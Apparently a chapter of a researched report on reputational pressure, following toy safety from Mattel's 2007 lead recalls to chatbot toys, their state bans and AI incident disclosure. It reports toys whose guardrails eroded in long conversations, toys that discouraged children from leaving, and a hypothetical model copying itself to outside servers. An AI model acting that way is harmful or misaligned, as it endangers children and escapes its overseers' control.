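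Freedman and colleagues also conclude from their sales figures that companies invest less in safety than would be best for the industry, though they did not measure that spending. Their argument applies best when shoppers cannot tell a careful maker from a careless one, as with lead in paint, which nobody can see. But shared blame also gives every company a reason to care about its competitors' conduct. A careful maker gains a good deal from a rule that binds careless ones, and a law is the surest way to bind them.

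### The industry asks for a law

Mattel dropped several contractors and promised more surprise inspections. It also promised tests of every batch of paint before use and of samples from every production run before the toys reached the shops. Toys "R" Us began requiring a test certificate for each batch. These measures covered only the companies that adopted them.

On 6 September 2007 the Toy Industry Association, whose members supply about 85 percent of the toys sold in the United States, went further and backed a federal requirement that all toys undergo safety testing. But its president, Carter Keithley, told senators that a private standards body should develop the procedures, which he preferred to a "top-down, Government-driven approach". Toys "R" Us had another motive, to avoid what Storch called a "patchwork quilt" of state laws. Illinois had already restricted lead in jewellery, and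 California and Vermont were considering stricter rules.

The Taipei Times (2007) reported that senators wanted more than the companies offered, including higher fines and possible prosecution of retailers that sold recalled goods. The CPSC lacked the staff and authority to police the companies' promises. It had opened in 1974 with 786 staff and had 401 by then. Its acting head, Nancy Nord, told the House that she had no authority to make companies certify that their toys were free of lead.

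President Bush signed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act on 14 August 2008, a year to the day after Mattel's largest recall. The Act cut the legal limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90 within a year. It also limited lead in the toy's material, first to 600 parts per million and then to 300. According to ToyDirectory's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*, a company must have an accredited outside laboratory test a children's product before importing it, and must certify that the product complies. Testing had been left to each brand's discretion, and the Act made it a condition of sale for all of them.

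Small makers that had never imported a leaded toy lost sales after the recalls and then had to pay laboratory fees. Such a fee is trivial when a company spreads it over half a million plastic ladders, but it can exceed the profit on fifty hand-carved trains. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)* records the worries of small businesses and of charities that resell used goods, as well as confusion over which products were exempt. Congress amended the law in 2011. Duvall, Yeung and Zilioli (2011) write in *Fixing the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act* that the amendments gave these businesses and charities some relief but left important concerns of industry and environmental groups unaddressed.

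Mattel agreed in 2009 to pay a $2.3 million penalty while denying that it had knowingly broken the law. The penalty was the CPSC's largest ever for importing or distributing a product that broke its rules, but it equalled less than four hours of the company's worldwide sales. The lost Christmas sales probably cost Mattel much more.

### The people who painted the toys

The toy industry already had a programme for its workers, in which auditing firms inspected factories against a code of conduct written by the International Council of Toy Industries and certified those that passed. Eio (2007), in *Statement of Peter Eio*, told senators that the scheme, then called the ICTI CARE Process and now the Ethical Toy Program, had registered 1,242 factories and certified 669. About 290 brands had pledged to buy only from certified factories by the end of 2009, and Walmart and Target accepted the certificate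 in place of their own audits. Eio called the scheme's board fully independent. It included people from outside the industry, but Hasbro's chairman was a co-chair and Debrowski of Mattel had a seat.

China Labor Watch, a campaign group based in New York, sent investigators into toy factories in 2007 and again in 2014. Its *Barbie, Mickey Mouse, Optimus Prime, Thomas the Tank Engine* lists the 2007 findings, including compulsory overtime, pay below the legal minimum and abusive managers. In 2015 the group investigated five suppliers to Hasbro and Mattel with about 20,000 workers, where Fortune (2015) reported poor fire safety and workers who had to give up earned wages if they quit. In 2016, according to China Labor Watch (2021), workers at four more factories worked 11 hours a day, six or seven days a week, for the minimum wage, and management picked the union's representatives.

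Certified factories could still have such conditions. Reuters Events reported on four where, according to China Labor Watch, workers did more than 80 hours of overtime a month. Chinese law allows 36, and Eio had told the Senate that the code required factories to obey Chinese law on working hours.

The programme disputes part of this. After a November 2019 report on five certified factories, it revisited them and found no evidence for many of the allegations, though it accepted that some were justified, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethical Toy Program follow-up investigation into allegations at certified factories* (2020). Neither side is neutral. China Labor Watch chose a handful of factories and wanted to find abuses, so its reports cannot show how common abuses are. The programme was checking factories it had certified itself, and the managers it interviewed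 knew the accusations.

### Why the buyer's child came first

In October 2007, weeks after the hearings on lead, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on sweatshops in the Chinese toy industry. The Act that Congress passed the following summer has no rules on the wages, hours or safety of the people who make toys. The severity of the harm can't explain why Congress acted on lead but not on working conditions. Few parents could point to a child whom a Barbie accessory had poisoned, while factory workers faced long hours and exposure to chemicals every day.

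Parents had a selfish reason to act, since they could protect their children at once by not buying a toy they feared contained lead. A shopper who disapproved of workers doing 80 hours of overtime a month would have had to give something up for a stranger, with no assurance that it would help. In the 1999 T-shirt survey, people said they would make such a sacrifice, but Nike's sales had grown through years of criticism.

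Lead was also far easier to prove than long working hours. It was in the toy itself, so a French supermarket could pay a laboratory to test for it. One congressman brought a handheld device to the House hearing that could detect lead in seconds. Testing a doll couldn't show how long its painter had worked, so someone had to take a job in the factory to find out.

Publicity about lead also depended on law. The United States had banned lead paint on toys in 1978, and companies had to report violations. Each recall came with an official notice naming the brand and the toy, which newspapers could print without investigating. No law required Mattel to announce that a supplier was overworking people. The sales losses of 2007 are therefore good evidence that a damaged reputation can hurt a brand severely, but weaker evidence that it can do so without laws like those on lead paint.

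Congress also had more power over the toys than over the factories that made them. It could keep toy trains with lead paint out of American shops, but it could not send inspectors to enforce limits on working hours in Chinese factories, and the workers there could not vote in American elections.

Brands can still respond quickly to strangers being harmed when the harm is large and visible enough. The Bangladesh Accord came within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse. But that took a disaster, while Mattel began pulling toys after a few failed paint tests. AI can also harm either customers or strangers. A talking toy that says something alarming does so in front of the buyer's child. A job applicant rejected by a retailer's software is more like the toy worker, because the rejection doesn't hurt the retailer's shoppers.

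## What happened when chatbots were put into toys?

On 12 June 2025 Mattel, the company at the centre of the 2007 recalls, announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Mattel promised to bring "the magic of AI" to play and expected to announce a first product later that year. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies had been talking since late 2024. Mattel's chief executive, Ynon Kreiz, wanted to make films, television and mobile games as well as toys, and OpenAI was courting companies that owned famous characters. OpenAI said Mattel's staff would also use ChatGPT to help develop products.

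The same month, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, asked Mattel to announce immediately that it would put no AI into children's toys. He argued that young children cannot fully tell play from reality, and that a toy with a human-sounding voice could draw them away from playing with other children, Tangermann reports in *As Controversy Grows, Mattel Scraps Plans for OpenAI Reveal This Year*. Mattel had not yet said what it would make, so campaigners had no product to test.

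Smaller companies were already selling toys with chatbots. A typical one sends the child's words over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. The toy company designs the character and usually rents the model. MediaPost's *Mattel Puts Brakes On OpenAI Collaboration* (2025) describes BubblePal, a ping-pong-sized ball that clips onto a child's soft toy and runs on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its maker, Haivivi, had sold more than 200,000 since mid-2024.

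### What PIRG found in the Kumma bear

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has published a report on dangerous toys every year for four decades. The 2025 edition came out on 13 November. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, bought four AI toys:

- Kumma, a teddy bear from a company called FoloToy
- Grok, a plush rocket from Curio, which shares only its name with Elon Musk's chatbot
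- Miko 3, a small robot
- Robot MINI, from a company called Little Learners

Companies market chatbot toys for ages 3 to 12, but mostly build them on the same technology as chatbots for adults. Murray and colleagues talked to the toys about sex, matches and knives, told them it was time to stop playing, and examined the parental controls and what the toys recorded. Two toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. One toy recorded only while the user held down a button, and another kept recording for ten seconds after the user stopped speaking. A third listened all the time, which the researchers discovered when it joined a nearby conversation.

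Kumma did worst in the tests. Combs (2025) reported that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. It also raised sexual ideas that the testers had not mentioned.

All the toys had some guardrails, which are instructions and filters meant to keep a chatbot away from certain subjects. These often worked at first. But the guardrails of three toys tended to "slowly break down" in conversations of ten minutes to an hour, according to the study, as quoted in Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids*. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

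The likely cause is that each time the child speaks, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, along with the toy company's hidden instructions. If the instructions run to 200 words and the bear and child together produce 100 words a minute, the instructions are nearly all of the text the model receives at the child's first question, but less than 5 percent of it after 40 minutes. The model is trained to continue a text in a way that fits what came before, so a conversation that has moved toward unsuitable topics tends to continue in that direction. PIRG documented the failure by testing the toys from the outside, so it had to infer the cause.

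A talking bear is harder to test than a painted train. A laboratory can measure the lead in the train's paint, and the amount will be the same next week. A chatbot can pass a five-minute check and fail in the twentieth minute, or give a different answer to the same question. Its maker can also change the model remotely after a family has bought the toy.

### OpenAI cuts off the bear's maker

One day after PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma, and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund told supporters by email that FoloToy had suspended sales of all its AI toys as a direct result of the report. PIRG had an interest in claiming credit, but the timing makes another explanation unlikely.

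FoloToy did an internal safety audit and had its Kumma bear back on sale by mid-December. OpenAI let the company use its models again. PIRG retested the bear and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks.

In Baron and Diermeier's model, the maker of a talking bear should concede little. FoloToy gave way within days, but it only had to make the bear's answers safer, which costs much less than ending its conversations permanently. FoloToy also depended on OpenAI, which could switch off the bear's conversation. OpenAI had its own reputation to protect, since the report named it as Mattel's partner and parents were suing it over ChatGPT's alleged part in their children's suicides. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, but the terms of the suspension stayed secret.

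### Why Mattel put off its first product

On 15 December Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Mattel would miss its target of announcing an OpenAI product that year. Mattel told Axios that it had nothing planned for the holiday season and that its first OpenAI product would be for "older customers and families". It also pointed out that OpenAI's developer interface supports only users aged 13 and over.

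After the site Futurism reported that Mattel had scrapped that year's launch of its first toy with OpenAI, a Mattel spokesperson stressed that the company had not scrapped its work on an "experience with OpenAI". Fairplay, a group that opposes marketing to children, treated the delay as a concession. In its *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025), it thanked Mattel for hearing its coalition's concerns and urged the company to make the delay permanent.

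Mattel gave no reason for the delay in the statements Futurism quoted. Campaigners can fairly claim some influence, because Mattel confirmed the delay a month after PIRG's report, in the middle of the Christmas season, while several groups were telling parents to avoid AI toys. But Public Citizen's objection in June had produced no visible change in six months. The November reports, by contrast, gave the press a specific toy bear and a transcript of what it had said.

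OpenAI's minimum age of 13 explains Mattel's choice of customers better than it explains the timing. The limit rules out a chatbot in a doll for five-year-olds, but Mattel could still have announced a game for adults in December.

Lawsuits may have mattered more. MediaPost argued that a well-known brand would find it hard to advertise an AI product while courts were hearing cases about technology, self-harm and suicide. The parents suing OpenAI were not suing Mattel, so the risk to Mattel was mainly to its reputation.

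Legislation can't have directly caused the delay. The first California bill on AI toys was printed on 31 December 2025, two weeks after Mattel confirmed the delay, though Mattel's lobbyists may have expected a bill. Mattel may also not have had a product ready, since companies often miss launch dates without a scandal. The most plausible explanation is that bad publicity and the lawsuits made a Christmas launch unattractive, but the evidence is circumstantial.

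Political pressure came in the new year, when state senator Steve Padilla, who introduced the California bill, sent seven questions to Kreiz and OpenAI's Sam Altman. In the letter, which the California State Senate published, he asked what ages the first products would be for, whether any would act as friends or companions, and whether regulators could see them before they went on sale. He also asked Kreiz to confirm a suggestion in an interview that Mattel was not planning an AI Barbie.

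Lawmakers still used Barbie as an example. City & State (2026) reported that in March 2026 Andrew Gounardes, a New York state senator, said there was "no way in hell" a teddy bear or Barbie doll should have a chatbot in it. Mattel had no such doll on sale. As in the clothing campaigns, the famous name attracted attention out of proportion to what the company had done.

No Mattel product with OpenAI's technology appears to have reached the public by early December 2026, almost 18 months after the announcement. Kreiz left for Paramount in October, and Roger Lynch took over (Zahn, 2026, *It's Official*). The headline products in Mattel's next quarterly results were Hot Wheels cars and toys from the film KPop Demon Hunters (Zahn, 2026, *Mattel Q3 Sales Climb as Hot Wheels, KPop Demon Hunters Deliver*).

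### What less known sellers did

Companies that few parents had heard of kept releasing AI toys. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* reported in December 2025 that China had more than 1,500 registered AI toy companies and that an Amazon search for AI toys returned over 1,000 products. PIRG had just published a second round of tests, which found that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, advertised by its maker as the "best gift for little ones", would describe sexual practices at length. Another Chinese toy told testers that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China.

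Miko, whose robots Walmart and Costco sold, had more of a reputation to protect and defended itself in detail. Ritvik Sharma, a senior vice president, told NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that facial recognition on the Miko 3 was optional, that the robot processed images without sending them to the cloud, and that parents could close a shutter over the camera. The company marketed its robots with the words "Genuine friendship", but Sharma denied that they were meant to make children attached only to the device, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. The Toy Association, the manufacturers' trade group, replied that responsible companies' toys must meet more than 100 federal safety standards and tests. A toy can talk about sex and still meet these requirements, which include rules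 on children's online privacy.

More tests followed in 2026. In January Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, judged 27 percent of AI toys' outputs inappropriate. Nearly half of the parents it polled had bought or considered buying one. When WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, tried the Alilo bunny and a smaller Miko robot, it found plenty of guardrails and warnings.

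The results differ partly because testers ask different questions. In one demonstration for NBC News, the Alilo bunny described a sexual practice after a long conversation in which the tester eventually asked about it by name, which few four-year-olds would do. These tests are good evidence of what a toy can say but weak evidence of how often children hear it, which nobody has measured in their homes. However, Kumma had raised new sexual ideas without being asked, and a toy for three-year-olds arguably shouldn't be able to produce such material.

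NBC News ran its own tests in 2026 and sent the findings to retailers. TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) lists the toys that retailers then removed. A dash means TechSpot reports no removal, possibly because the retailer did not sell the toy.

| Toy | What testers heard | Amazon | Walmart | Target | Macy's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contixo AI Pixie Paw cat, for ages 3 and up | Descriptions of firing squads and massacres | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
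| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Detailed descriptions of sex | Removed | Removed | – | Removed |
| GoLabs AI Panda | Detailed descriptions of sex, and where a gun might be in a home | Removed | Removed | – | – |

PIRG and NBC News had publicised the bunny's conversations in December 2025, yet Amazon, Walmart and Macy's were still selling it when NBC News contacted them in 2026. Macy's said it had received no customer complaints about the toys and had removed them because of NBC's concerns. So the shops were responding to a reporter's request for comment, and they acted on the toys the reporter named. Walmart pointed to its rules for outside sellers, who list their own goods on its website. Target gave no statement. Contixo took the cat off its own site and did not answer several requests for comment.

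Federal agencies had a narrower tool in privacy law, which covers the data a toy collects about a child but not what the toy tells the child, such as where to look for knives. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice took legal action against Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys, accusing it of letting another company collect the precise location of children under 13 without their parents' consent.

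On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety advocates and technology experts asked the chief executives of Amazon and eBay to ban all AI toys from their sites. Amazon told reporters that it would restrict sales in places where the law prohibits the toys.

### What the California and New York laws prohibit

California's law, SB 867, passed the state Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It covers children under 16, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). Other accounts give different ages because legislators changed the age twice. The bill that Senator Steve Padilla introduced defined a toy as a product for children aged 12 or younger (California State Senate, 2025), though Axios' *A California lawmaker looks to ban AI chatbots in toys* (2026) described it as covering those under 12.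 By June the bill covered children under 18, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A press release from Padilla's office on the final vote, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, gives both 16 and 18.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys at a Harlem toy shop on 24 November (King, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). In March, her office had not committed to supporting Gounardes's bill. The table compares the California law with the text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

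| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Toys covered | Physical products for play by children under 16 | Toys for children aged 12 or younger |
| In force | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | For five years from 22 February 2027 |
| Who can sue | A person injured by a violation | The attorney general, who need not prove any injury |
| Cost of a violation | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day |

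New York took its age limit from the definition of a children's toy in the law Congress passed after the lead recalls. Both states ban making the toys as well as selling them. Neither ban was in force for the 2026 Christmas season.

The bans apply only to talking toys that count as "companion" chatbots. Under California's definition, a companion chatbot gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs, and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. The definition exempts video game characters that talk only about the game, and voice assistants that don't build a relationship with the user. The maker of a talking bear that doesn't store past conversations might therefore argue that its bear is legal.

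New York's text has another possible gap. It forbids anyone to sell a chatbot toy, but it lets the attorney general sue only an "operator", defined as someone who operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. Elsewhere the text lists operators and sellers separately. A shop might argue that it only sold a toy containing someone else's chatbot, and a court would have to decide whether selling counts as providing.

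The laws also limit Mattel's plan for "older customers". A doll with a companion chatbot for 14-year-olds would meet OpenAI's age limit and be legal in New York, but Mattel could not make or sell it in California, where it is based. California's ban covers only physical products, so it would not apply to a phone app.

Other legislatures have moved more slowly. By June 2026 a member of Congress had introduced a federal bill and a Maryland bill had failed to pass, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

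### Would publicity have been enough?

Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argued against the California bill in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026), two weeks before Newsom signed it. He considers the case of Kumma the best evidence that scrutiny works. Testers found the problem, the public learned of it, and the company fixed the bear within weeks, without a ban.

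Hinduja also argues that a ban gives companies no reason to invest in safety, because it treats a toy with working parental controls and a transcript for parents the same as one with neither. Hinduja further objects that a ban does not cover the chatbots on phones and tablets, which reach far more children. In a national survey by Hinduja and Justin Patchin, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those reported at least one harmful experience. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* adds that lawmakers will still have to decide how to regulate the toys when the ban expires.

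Hinduja also doubts that a pause will teach anyone much, because researchers cannot study a year of ordinary use if no family can buy the toy. He describes a University of Cambridge study in which researchers watched 14 young children play with an AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. The Cambridge team asked for clear labels, enforceable standards and testing with children before release.

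Children Now (2026), which sponsored the California bill, replies that a single flaw could affect millions of children at once, and that updates can change a toy's behaviour after purchase. If so, parents can learn little from Kumma's successful retest in December 2025 about how the bear will behave in December 2026.

The other toys are a bigger problem for Hinduja's argument. Publicity got Kumma fixed partly because FoloToy depended on a supplier willing to cut it off. The Alilo bunny received similar publicity a month later, but large retailers were still selling it the following year. PIRG had tested seven AI toys in all, according to *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026). That is less than 1 percent of the number NBC News found on Amazon. Public testing can lead companies to fix the toys that testers buy, but parents have no way to know about the rest.

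Hinduja's argument about research is stronger. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* describes a task force of state agencies that would study the risks during the five-year moratorium, but the text of the bill contains no such task force and no money for one. Hinduja doesn't want to leave the matter to publicity either. He wants a law that sets standards instead of a ban.

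### Who changed, and for how long

The only change in Mattel's practice was that it did not launch its planned AI product. Anyone can confirm that in toy shops, but nobody outside the company can see what it is developing. The delay has lasted a year, though Mattel never promised to make it permanent. Its competitors did not follow. Miko kept promoting its robots, and hundreds of smaller companies kept selling theirs.

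FoloToy does better on the first two tests. It withdrew its bear, changed it and put it back on sale, and PIRG could buy the same bear and ask it the same questions. It is unknown whether the fix lasted, because the published retest came only a month after the first report. Alilo did not take similar precautions, although PIRG had published its first report a month before it exposed problems with Alilo's bunny.

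Four competing retailers removed the Pixie Paw because NBC News had contacted major retailers together, and any shopper could confirm the removal by searching their websites. But the retailers' statements include no rule requiring tests of the next toy, and an outside seller on a marketplace can list a similar toy under a new name. Macy's said it was continuing to review what it sells, but outsiders cannot measure that promise.

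The little-known sellers, which have little reputation to lose, changed least. Contixo withdrew its toy cat without explaining why, and a search of its site confirmed only the withdrawal. Reporters can embarrass shops into dropping these companies' toys, but that removes only a few products from a market of more than a thousand.

The state bans put more pressure on the marketplaces. Advocates had asked Amazon to drop AI toys everywhere, but it told reporters only that it would restrict sales where the toys are illegal. From 1 January 2027, Californians will be able to check whether it does so by searching the site for AI toys.

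## Which AI harms cost a company customers or investors?

The retailers that removed talking toys in 2026 behaved as if an AI scandal could cost them money. That belief can be checked against what companies tell their investors. A company listed in the United States must describe its material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be held liable if the description is misleading, so it has a reason to mention any harm that could seriously damage its sales or share price.

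AI now appears in many of these descriptions. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers over 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. But many of the warnings were generic, and counting them does not show whether companies had warned about the harms that later happened.

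### Comparing warnings with incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares incidents in which AI systems contributed to harm with the AI risks that companies warn investors about. The researchers collected 9,001 such incidents since 2016 from three public databases and identified the companies that had provided or deployed each system. They then gathered 18,229 filings that 328 of these companies had made to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, false information and security weaknesses. On samples, the models agreed closely with a human coder.

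For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the harm. The researchers checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next report.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
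| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, which threatened their income and the country's press freedom. But Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or afterwards.

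Filings mentioned the type of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, in which AI makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. The share for harms involving discrimination, privacy, employment and unsafe use was in between. The share of these harms whose risk type filings left out fell from 76 percent before 2024 to 30 percent since, while the share for harms to society fell only from 99 to 96 percent.

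A company that warns about many risks will sometimes predict an incident by chance. To estimate how often this happens, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 29 percent of the harms to society, but they actually warned of 1 percent.

Companies that built AI had warned in advance about the type of risk in 58 percent of their incidents, compared with 24 percent for companies that only deployed someone else's system. This gap fits poorly with the idea that deployers, such as consumer brands with rented chatbots, have most of the reputational exposure. Deployers may think a general warning about faulty products is enough, or they may expect one bad chatbot to cost them very little.

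Company size probably matters too, because a harm that would ruin a small firm may be too minor for Amazon's investors to notice. Amazon had warned about the relevant type of risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72.

### What a filing reveals about reputation

A warning in a company's filing is evidence that the company thought a risk might matter to investors, but it does not show that any customer left. Many of these warnings describe harm only to the company itself, and they mix damage to its reputation with lawsuits, fines and lost revenue. A warning about discrimination, for example, might reflect a fear of angry shoppers or of lawsuits.

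A missing warning is also ambiguous, because the harm may have cost the company nothing or the company may have kept quiet about a real cost. Allmendinger and colleagues cannot tell which, since they observe only disclosures, not losses, but they lean toward the first explanation. Companies mention discrimination and loss of privacy far more often than disinformation. People who suffer the first two harms can complain, sue or leave, while disinformation seldom gives any one person a legal claim.

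The method is generous to companies in one respect, because it counts a vague sentence about the right type of risk as a warning. Even when a warning about any AI harm counted, 26 percent of incidents had none. The databases rely on news reports, so they miss harms that no journalist discovered. The sample also leaves out companies that do not file with the regulator, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any of the listed companies except Alphabet.

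Investors learn little from company filings about AI incidents that have already happened. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents, and only 1 percent led a company to add a reference to the specific product or harm in its filings. Campaigners would find more in newspapers. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) draws on lessons from cybersecurity to propose that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K, the filing that announces important events between regular reports.

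Disclosure can change behaviour when it is specific. Injuries at American mines fell after a law made operators include their safety records in financial reports, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. A mine's record lists violations that an inspector found at a named site, while an AI warning usually describes something that could happen at any company.

### Share prices after AI failures

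Economists usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. They use the market's movement to estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the news, then subtract that estimate from the shares' actual movement. If shares fall 3 percent over three days and the estimate was a fall of 1 percent, the "abnormal" return is −2 percent.

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order resembles the pattern in the filings. Wrong answers give customers a defective service, but the people an unfair system rejects may never have been customers.

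Small firms lost more than large ones, probably because one failure affects a bigger part of their business. The campaigners prefer famous targets, which get more press coverage for the same mistake, but the mistake may barely move a famous company's share price.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger figure, an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04 percent at five American banks and financial firms after AI incidents. Event studies of cyberattacks, which cover hundreds of cases, tend to find losses of around 1 percent. With five firms, one that lost half its value would account for ten points of the average. The firms with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, so some may have been in trouble for other reasons. Across the financial industry,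 the loss over three days was 0.13 percent, or $13 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

Even a careful event study can misjudge the damage if the news affects rivals. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economic consulting firm Brattle, uses the chip makers Intel and AMD as an example. Bad news at Intel may lift AMD's shares, which raises an industry index that includes AMD. Measured against that index, Intel's fall looks worse than it was. If investors blame the rivals too, the fall looks smaller than it was. Suppose a scandal lowers one company's value by 10 percent and its rivals' by 4 percent. An analyst who uses the rivals as the benchmark will report a fall of only 6 percent.

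Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Tianqi Jiang and others, published in 2026, which found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Perhaps investors had allowed for the risk, or perhaps the companies that disclose most are large ones whose shares would have moved little anyway. If disclosure itself reduces the reaction, a company can limit the fall in its share price after a failure by adding a sentence to its annual report, without making its AI any safer.

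This evidence does not establish how long the losses last. Event studies concentrate on the first days after a scandal because, over three months, earnings reports, product launches and interest rates also move the share price, making the scandal's effect hard to isolate. A three-day fall may be permanent or may reverse by the end of the month.

Investors can react strongly to AI. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) reported that IBM's shares fell 13 percent in February after Anthropic made an announcement about legacy code, the old software many companies still run. DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard each fell by 4 percent or more after a pessimistic memo about AI mentioned them. The memo's readers feared that AI would damage these companies' businesses, and nobody was accusing the companies of using it harmfully. Investors were protecting their profits,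 which gives them a reason to punish an AI harm only when they expect it to cost the company money.

### What buyers say and what they buy

Customers have more varied reasons for blaming a company. According to De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, people tend to blame the AI first when it fails, and to lose trust in other AI systems as well. They judge a system more harshly if its maker has given it human traits, and they blame a company more if it exaggerated what its AI could do. They are also outraged by software programmed to favour one group over another.

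Several of these reactions would hurt a company that sells a talking bear. The bear has a name, a face and a friendly voice, and its advertising may promise a companion. If another company's bear misbehaves, parents may distrust this one too, much as the 2007 toy recalls hurt companies that had recalled nothing. De Freitas advises managers to prepare for failures and to describe their AI honestly. Both steps cost much less than making the AI safer, although honest descriptions give customers a better idea of the risk.

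Blame costs a company money only if people act on it, and most of Nike's customers did not. Surveys can overstate the danger because interviewers tell respondents about an AI failure that real customers may never hear of. The people who deleted ChatGPT in February 2026 did act, but they were protesting a military contract, not a failure of the chatbot.

Sales figures would be better evidence, but they are hard to get for AI failures. The economists who studied the toy recalls could compare sales of one type of toy with sales of another, because sales records list each toy separately. They have no similar entry for a chatbot's bad advice. When a customer closes a bank account, the bank may not know whether the reason was its chatbot or its fees. A researcher could compare branches or regions where a company introduced the AI with those where it did not, but the company controls that information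 and has little reason to publish an embarrassing result.

Customers' stated intentions can still influence a company that believes them. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company responds to the loss it expects if it refuses to change. Suppose a retailer's survey finds that 30 percent of customers would leave after an AI scandal, but only 3 percent really would. A manager who trusts the survey will concede far more to campaigners than is good for the owners. But the threat would probably weaken after a few scandals in which customers stayed, as managers learned to discount what people tell pollsters.

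### When the victim is not the customer

The ranking of harms in the filings and in the share price study fits an old distinction in the economics of accidents, between those that hurt a company's customers and those that hurt other people. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) applies it to the companies developing the most powerful AI models. Customers pay less for a product they think is dangerous, which gives its maker some reason to be careful. People who aren't customers can't lower the price, so how careful the company is about harming them depends much more on courts and regulators. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in concluding that markets need help from insurers, but this part of the argument is standard.

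His examples for AI fall into four groups.

| Who is harmed | Small, frequent harm | Large, rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A user takes bad advice from a chatbot and suffers a minor loss | A coding agent puts a bug into software that many other systems depend on, and they shut down |
| Other people | A model reproduces an author's copyrighted work | A model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits serious cybercrimes |

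Fraud can do serious harm to outsiders before the company involved suffers for it. Criminals use AI to make fake videos of celebrities and run them as investment advertisements on Facebook. The victims lose their savings, while Facebook's owner, Meta, is paid for the advertisements and American law broadly protects it from liability for what others post. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk in 42 percent of fraud incidents. But when companies had not mentioned fraud before an incident, they added it afterwards 25 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for most other harms. The researchers take this as a sign that companies disclose fraud once they come under pressure.

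Other harms do not drive customers away because customers cannot see the AI or judge it. Trout thinks consumers are fairly well informed about how reliable chatbots are from day to day, because independent testers publish how often chatbots invent facts. However, few consumers know what a company does with their data. Business customers have more trouble judging an AI system, because its effects on a whole organisation are hard to foresee and its provider can change it at any time. A furniture chain that wants to protect its name may therefore be unable to tell a safe chatbot from a risky one. In the economic models Trout reviews, the less buyers can tell about a product's safety, the further its makers fall short of the care that would be best for society.

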